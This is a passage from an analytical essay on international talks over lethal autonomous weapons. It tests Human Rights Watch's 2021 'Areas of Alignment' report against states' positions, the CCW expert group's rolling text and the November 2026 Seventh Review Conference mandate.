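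Supporters of a treaty replied that the uncertainty was a reason for new law. A December paper by Human Rights Watch (2021) quotes Ecuador on the "lack of clarity about how IHL applies" to these weapons, and the Philippines, which called existing norms "ill-equipped" for the changing nature of warfare. Both sides thus accepted that the law needed further work. The United States wanted that work to produce shared understandings and good practice, while Ecuador and the Philippines saw a need to develop the law.

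In June 2021 Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a joint discussion paper that built on four elements Chile had proposed for further work. Human Rights Watch cites it as an example of group proposals whose "basic elements" for prohibiting and regulating the weapons "are the same" and could form the basis of a treaty. This overstates the agreement. The five governments took up Chile's topics, but Chile wanted binding rules and bans, and the United States opposed any treaty. In 2022 the five governments and South Korea proposed non-treaty measures, as the title of their paper, *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies*, indicates.

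### France, Germany and China

Human Rights Watch has a better case when it cites France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021) among the aligned proposals. Like the proposed treaty, the paper has two parts. States would commit not to develop, produce or use lethal weapons "operating completely outside human chain of command and control". They would keep "appropriate/sufficient human control" over the rest by understanding how a system works, setting its targets and limits in time and space, and approving any substantial change to its mission.

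Many of these measures match the components of control in the 2019 treaty elements, but the outline is less strict. It refers to principles and national measures, and does not require a treaty. An operator would need to be able to deactivate a weapon "unless technically not feasible", an exception that could exempt the systems that most need this control. Its ban is about as narrow as the formula that Article 36 criticised for prohibiting almost nothing, and does not cover weapons that target people.

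China called for a legally binding treaty, which Human Rights Watch supports and the United States opposes, but the ban China proposed is narrow and would let countries develop and produce the weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2021), which advises the US Congress, lists China under "other" in its table of countries that support or oppose a preemptive ban. Placing countries on a single scale from opponents to supporters is therefore misleading.

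### The vagueness of "meaningful human control"

Critics often say that "meaningful human control" is too vague to be a legal standard. The vagueness also weakens the evidence of agreement, because governments can endorse a phrase more easily when each can decide what it means. The 16 could include both a state that wants an operator to supervise every strike and one that is satisfied with a careful decision to launch.

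Some of the term's supporters acknowledge part of the problem. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) argues that a legal obligation to retain meaningful human control is necessary and feasible, but hard to achieve in the CCW because it requires new diplomatic language. He also cites the military value of autonomy as an obstacle, so better drafting alone would not produce a treaty. After the September meeting, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that states still had to determine "the type and extent of human control" that the law and ethics require.

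Docherty defends putting the term in a treaty by arguing that courts and governments can clarify it over time. But this argument is not evidence that the governments that used the term in 2020 meant the same thing by it.

### What supports the report's reading

Much of *Areas of Alignment* is more careful than its sentence about a majority. In the introduction, Human Rights Watch attributes the agreement on combining prohibitions and regulations to "states parties that favored new law", and many of its examples come from such states. The agreement among those governments was substantial. Human Rights Watch also concedes in the conclusion that the groups "will need to reconcile the nuances of their positions", although the difference between a treaty and a list of good practices is larger than "nuances" suggests.

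Proposals from June 2021 also supported the report, and Human Rights Watch describes them as "even stronger and more specific" than the speeches of 2020. Brazil, Chile and Mexico submitted elements for a framework that would lead to a legally binding instrument. Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay submitted another paper, which recommended a ban on weapons that target people. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the informal discussions on autonomous weapon systems* (2021) welcomes that recommendation. According to Bruun, Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Palestine had joined these six by late September. The group's explicit proposal is better evidence of support for the second ban than the count of 13.

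By then, 105 states parties had submitted recommendations, individually or in groups. The campaign saw a structure of prohibitions and positive obligations in papers from a majority of the CCW's members, but it acknowledged "some divergence" on the details of the rules and their legal status. Writing for the campaign on the day Human Rights Watch released its report, Moyes (2021), in *Drawing bold moral lines against autonomy in weapon systems*, also saw many states moving towards this two-part structure but still differing on where to draw some of the boundaries and whether the result should be a legal instrument or best practices. This account describes the evidence more accurately than the claim that the basic elements were the same.

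The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a special role in promoting international humanitarian law, had proposed a similar structure in May 2021. According to Human Rights Watch's summary, it called for a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to regulate the others so that humans keep control. Predictability, the basis of the first ban, is somewhat easier to test than whether human control is meaningful.

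The Red Cross is not part of the campaign, and its support makes it harder to dismiss the two-part treaty as one coalition's idea. But it had followed the same talks from the beginning and heard the same arguments, so it did not reach its position in isolation. It also has no vote in the CCW.

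## What happened to the recommendations, December 2021 to November 2026

States parties did not adopt the main recommendation of *Areas of Alignment*. The Sixth Review Conference, held in Geneva from 13 to 17 December 2021, gave the GGE no mandate to negotiate. According to a GGE document from the United Nations (2022), the conference decided that the group would continue its work and "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The group could take the CCW's existing protocols as an example, which gave supporters of a treaty a basis for their case, but "measures" could equally mean a list of good practices.

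Russia, India and the United States were among the countries that doubted the need for a treaty, according to sources cited in Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’*. Neil Davison of the Red Cross called the lack of a deal "a real missed opportunity". Clare Conboy of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots expected countries such as New Zealand or Austria to begin negotiations outside the United Nations, but none had done so by November 2026.

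### The search for another forum

Human Rights Watch and the clinic had prepared for this result. Shortly before the conference, Human Rights Watch published *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, which proposed two alternatives to the CCW: an independent process run by willing states, or negotiations through the UN General Assembly. The paper also gives a fuller account of the opposition than *Areas of Alignment*. It names India, Russia and the United States as opponents of a treaty, and notes that China had no clear position on whether existing law was adequate. It also reports that at least 20 individual states and the Non-Aligned Movement argued for new law at the GGE's September 2021 session.

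An alternative forum would probably produce a treaty without the main military powers, but "Areas of Alignment" argued that such a treaty could still work, citing the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The United States never joined that convention, yet by 2021 it had launched only one cluster munition strike since other states adopted it in 2008. The example became weaker in 2023, when the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine.

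The two organisations developed the fallback in *An Agenda for Action* (November 2022), which compares the processes behind earlier disarmament treaties. They recommended a forum that decides by vote, sets firm deadlines and is open to all states. Costa Rica hosted a conference on autonomous weapons outside the CCW in 2023, and Austria hosted another in 2024, but neither conference opened negotiations.

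The General Assembly took up the subject in 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, has voted on a resolution each autumn since then.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on countries' views |
| 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York |
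| 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the GGE's draft elements, with a view to future negotiations |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on an instrument by CCW states parties |

Russia and Belarus opposed all four resolutions, and the United States opposed only the last two. In 2026 the other opponents were Israel and North Korea, and China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the UN documents.

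The consultations took place in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025, and 96 countries attended. States outside the CCW could take part, and the agenda could extend beyond the laws of war. Two weeks earlier, Human Rights Watch and the clinic had published *A Hazard to Human Rights*, which argues that autonomous weapons would also threaten rights when used in policing, including the right to peaceful assembly.

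Human Rights Watch had proposed the Assembly as a replacement for the CCW. The Assembly could have opened treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it had for nuclear weapons. Instead, supporters used it to press the CCW for a mandate, and the resolutions of 2025 and 2026 referred the matter back to Geneva.

### Three years of work on a rolling text

In November 2023 the CCW's annual meeting gave the GGE a new mandate, to be completed by the end of 2026. The group was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The Netherlands' Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament called the mandate "a carefully crafted formula" in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing under the General Assembly's 2024 resolution. The wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same draft, since an "instrument"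 could be binding or voluntary.

The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced a draft during the second session of 2024 and revised it from session to session. Delegates called it the rolling text. He described it as a synthesis of states' proposals and the group's earlier work, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. The group met formally for 30 days over its three-year mandate and used the draft to guide its work for the last two and a half years.

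Support for using the draft as a basis for negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil made a statement supporting this on behalf of 42 countries (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). According to WILPF, the women's peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will, the number passed 70 during the March 2026 session, when a group of African states joined.

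The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any delegation could reopen any paragraph in the last session. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had done so at the last minute, and that the group had deleted important paragraphs and fundamentally changed others. The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

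### How the text compares with the proposed treaty

The elements adopted in September 2026 contain much of the regulation that Human Rights Watch and the clinic wanted, but neither of their two bans.

| Proposal in *Areas of Alignment* | Elements of September 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force | Human judgement and control, to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict | Weakened |
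| Ban on weapons that lack meaningful human control | Existing prohibitions in IHL | Dropped as a new rule |
| Ban on weapons that target people | Appropriate limits on types of target | Dropped |
| Positive obligations for other weapons | Limits on use, means of deactivation, measures against bias | Mostly kept |
| Legally binding instrument | No decision on legal form | Left open |

**Scope.** The December 2025 text describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention, which is close to the campaign's definition. 日本時事新聞 reports that the September version excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and time. The rules would thus not cover a missile that homes in on a particular ship chosen by the people launching it.

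**The general duty.** The GGE did not adopt the phrase "meaningful human control". In 2025 the chair's papers instead used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists as the subject of one paper. This compromise gave supporters of a treaty the word "control", which had been missing from the group's 2021 recommendations, and gave their opponents "judgement" and "context-appropriate", the kind of wording that Article 36 had argued against in 2016.

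The purpose of the duty also narrowed. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that control and human judgement serve to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch wanted a duty that would stand on its own, partly for moral reasons, and would also bind police forces. Under the GGE's version, a government that believes its weapon complies with IHL has no separate moral standard to meet. The ICRC continued to ask for the stronger wording, calling on states to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force" in the full title of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement it issued during the Review Conference.

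**The ban on weapons without control.** The elements affirm the prohibitions that already follow from IHL. According to 日本時事新聞, the Red Cross said in a working paper that the GGE had failed to agree on new prohibitions or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles. It added that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had broad support but did not reach the final text. That ban was the Red Cross's closest equivalent to the one *Areas of Alignment* proposed. Some of its substance survives in the risk-reduction measures, which are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects. But such a requirement is easier to satisfy on paper than a ban on developing and producing the weapon.

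The ban on targeting people is the recommendation most clearly lost. The Red Cross listed it as a matter still to be settled in negotiations on a protocol. States are to limit the types of target "appropriately", which could lead an army to rule out people as targets but does not require it to.

**Positive obligations.** The text includes most of the operational components of control. States should operate the weapons under responsible human command and control, and limit the scale, duration and area of an operation. They should be able to stop or disable a weapon "where feasible", an exception that resembles the one in the Franco-German outline of 2021 and could exempt a weapon that flies beyond the range of its communication link. The elements also call for measures against biased data and against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Responsibility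 for using the weapon cannot pass to the machine.

The loitering munition in the earlier example shows the practical difference. Under the September elements, an army could keep the version with a camera that recognises people if it could use the weapon in line with IHL and set suitable limits. The version that adds targets nobody has approved would be hard to reconcile with the requirements to control the weapon and understand its effects, but it would not be explicitly banned. The version that attacks radar emitters for one hour would face much the same rules as under the proposed treaty.

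Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said that the final report did not fully reflect the progress made in the group, but gave states "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations". This position was sensible for an organisation that wanted a mandate in November, since negotiators could still add the missing bans. However, the opponents who had removed language from the elements would have to accept that language in a protocol.

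### The Seventh Review Conference

At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria warned that another mandate for discussion would settle none of the remaining questions. Russia wanted the GGE to stay a forum for discussion. Its delegate repeated that new restrictions were unnecessary and that each state should choose its own form of human control. He also said that taking the issue to any other forum would be counterproductive.

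Three proposals then competed:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year.
- Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference committee responsible for the subject, proposed 15 days of negotiations in both 2027 and 2028, as Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports. His draft protocol would be due in 2028.
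- The United States proposed a voluntary instrument, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031. It argued that states could revise such a document as technology changed and could apply it at once, without waiting for ratification.

The conference opened on 16 November. By its midpoint, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). If all of them were states parties, that is 77% of the CCW's 128 members, compared with just over half in 2020. The majority that *Areas of Alignment* had asserted on thin evidence was now large. The count was still well below the 163 votes for the General Assembly's resolution three weeks earlier, partly because the Assembly has more members and partly because a country could vote for negotiations without committing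 to a binding result.

The support of 98 states was not enough under the consensus rule. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to the Reuters dispatch *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026). Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The conference never adopted those rules or its agenda. Delegates argued for hours over a few words and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

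They agreed that the GGE would draft an instrument over the next two years. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, announced a decision to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". He explains in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that delegates had settled on "elaborate". The 2021 decision had also used "elaborate", but it told the GGE to elaborate "possible measures" rather than an instrument.

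日本時事新聞 sets out the terms from the adopted final document. The instrument is to specify which principles and requirements of IHL apply to these weapons and how states should implement them. The GGE must also consider whether the law needs further codification and development, and recommend a legal form, including whether states parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. It will meet for ten days a year, as the United States had proposed, and report to the annual meeting in 2028, the year Schialer had proposed. The 2027 sessions will run from 1 to 5 March and 30 August to 3 September. The conference also endorsed the September elements, which will serve as the basis for the draft.

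The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but allowed that the glass might be half empty, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Negotiators told NPR that the agreement was better than nothing (*Killer robots*, 2026). Thöni expected the process to establish which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can regulate, a division that resembles the two-part structure in *Areas of Alignment*.

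Campaigners saw the outcome as a failure. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing", and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity but thought the large majority for negotiations was a strong signal. The Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with risks from advanced technology, gave up on the forum. The full title of its *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) ends with "We must take the issue elsewhere".

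The mandate is an advance because the GGE must now produce a complete text and address its legal form. But *Areas of Alignment* recommended negotiating and swiftly adopting a binding instrument, and by that measure the conference failed, as its predecessor had in 2021. The GGE must also agree on its recommendation by consensus, and the United States and Russia have given no sign that they will change their positions.

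### The report's own influence

It is hard to show that *Areas of Alignment* caused any of these developments. The 2023 mandate directed the GGE to the CCW's existing protocols and to proposals by states parties, and In den Bosch traced the rolling text to states' proposals and the group's own earlier work. He thanked civil society and academia but did not name any publication. Even if scholars cited the report, that would not show that it had changed any government's position.

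The timing is also a reason not to make a strong claim about the report's influence. The Red Cross proposed its combination of bans and regulations in May 2021, and France and Germany published their two-part outline in June. *Areas of Alignment* appeared in August and cited some of these proposals as evidence. If a later text has the same structure, it could have come from any of the three.

The ideas most closely associated with Human Rights Watch and the campaign are a better test of influence. The GGE adopted neither the ban on targeting people nor a duty of meaningful human control that goes beyond IHL. The recommendations it did adopt, such as limits on time and area, already had the support of governments like France and Germany. This pattern fits similar ideas developing in parallel better than it fits direct influence.

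The two organisations may have had more effect through their earlier work and their presence at the talks. Their 2019 treaty elements preceded the June 2021 paper in which six states recommended a ban on targeting people, but Article 36 had made the same case in 2019, so the source of the recommendation is uncertain. Campaigners also had access to the drafting. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, describes an online consultation on 28 January 2026 at which the chair presented his latest changes to observers, including civil society groups. Such meetings could plausibly have given campaigners influence, but it would be hard to trace.

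The fallback recommendation has a similar history. The General Assembly took up the issue of autonomous weapons two years after Human Rights Watch proposed it as a forum. But New Zealand's disarmament minister had suggested a separate effort before the report appeared, and repeated failures in Geneva gave governments reason enough to look elsewhere.
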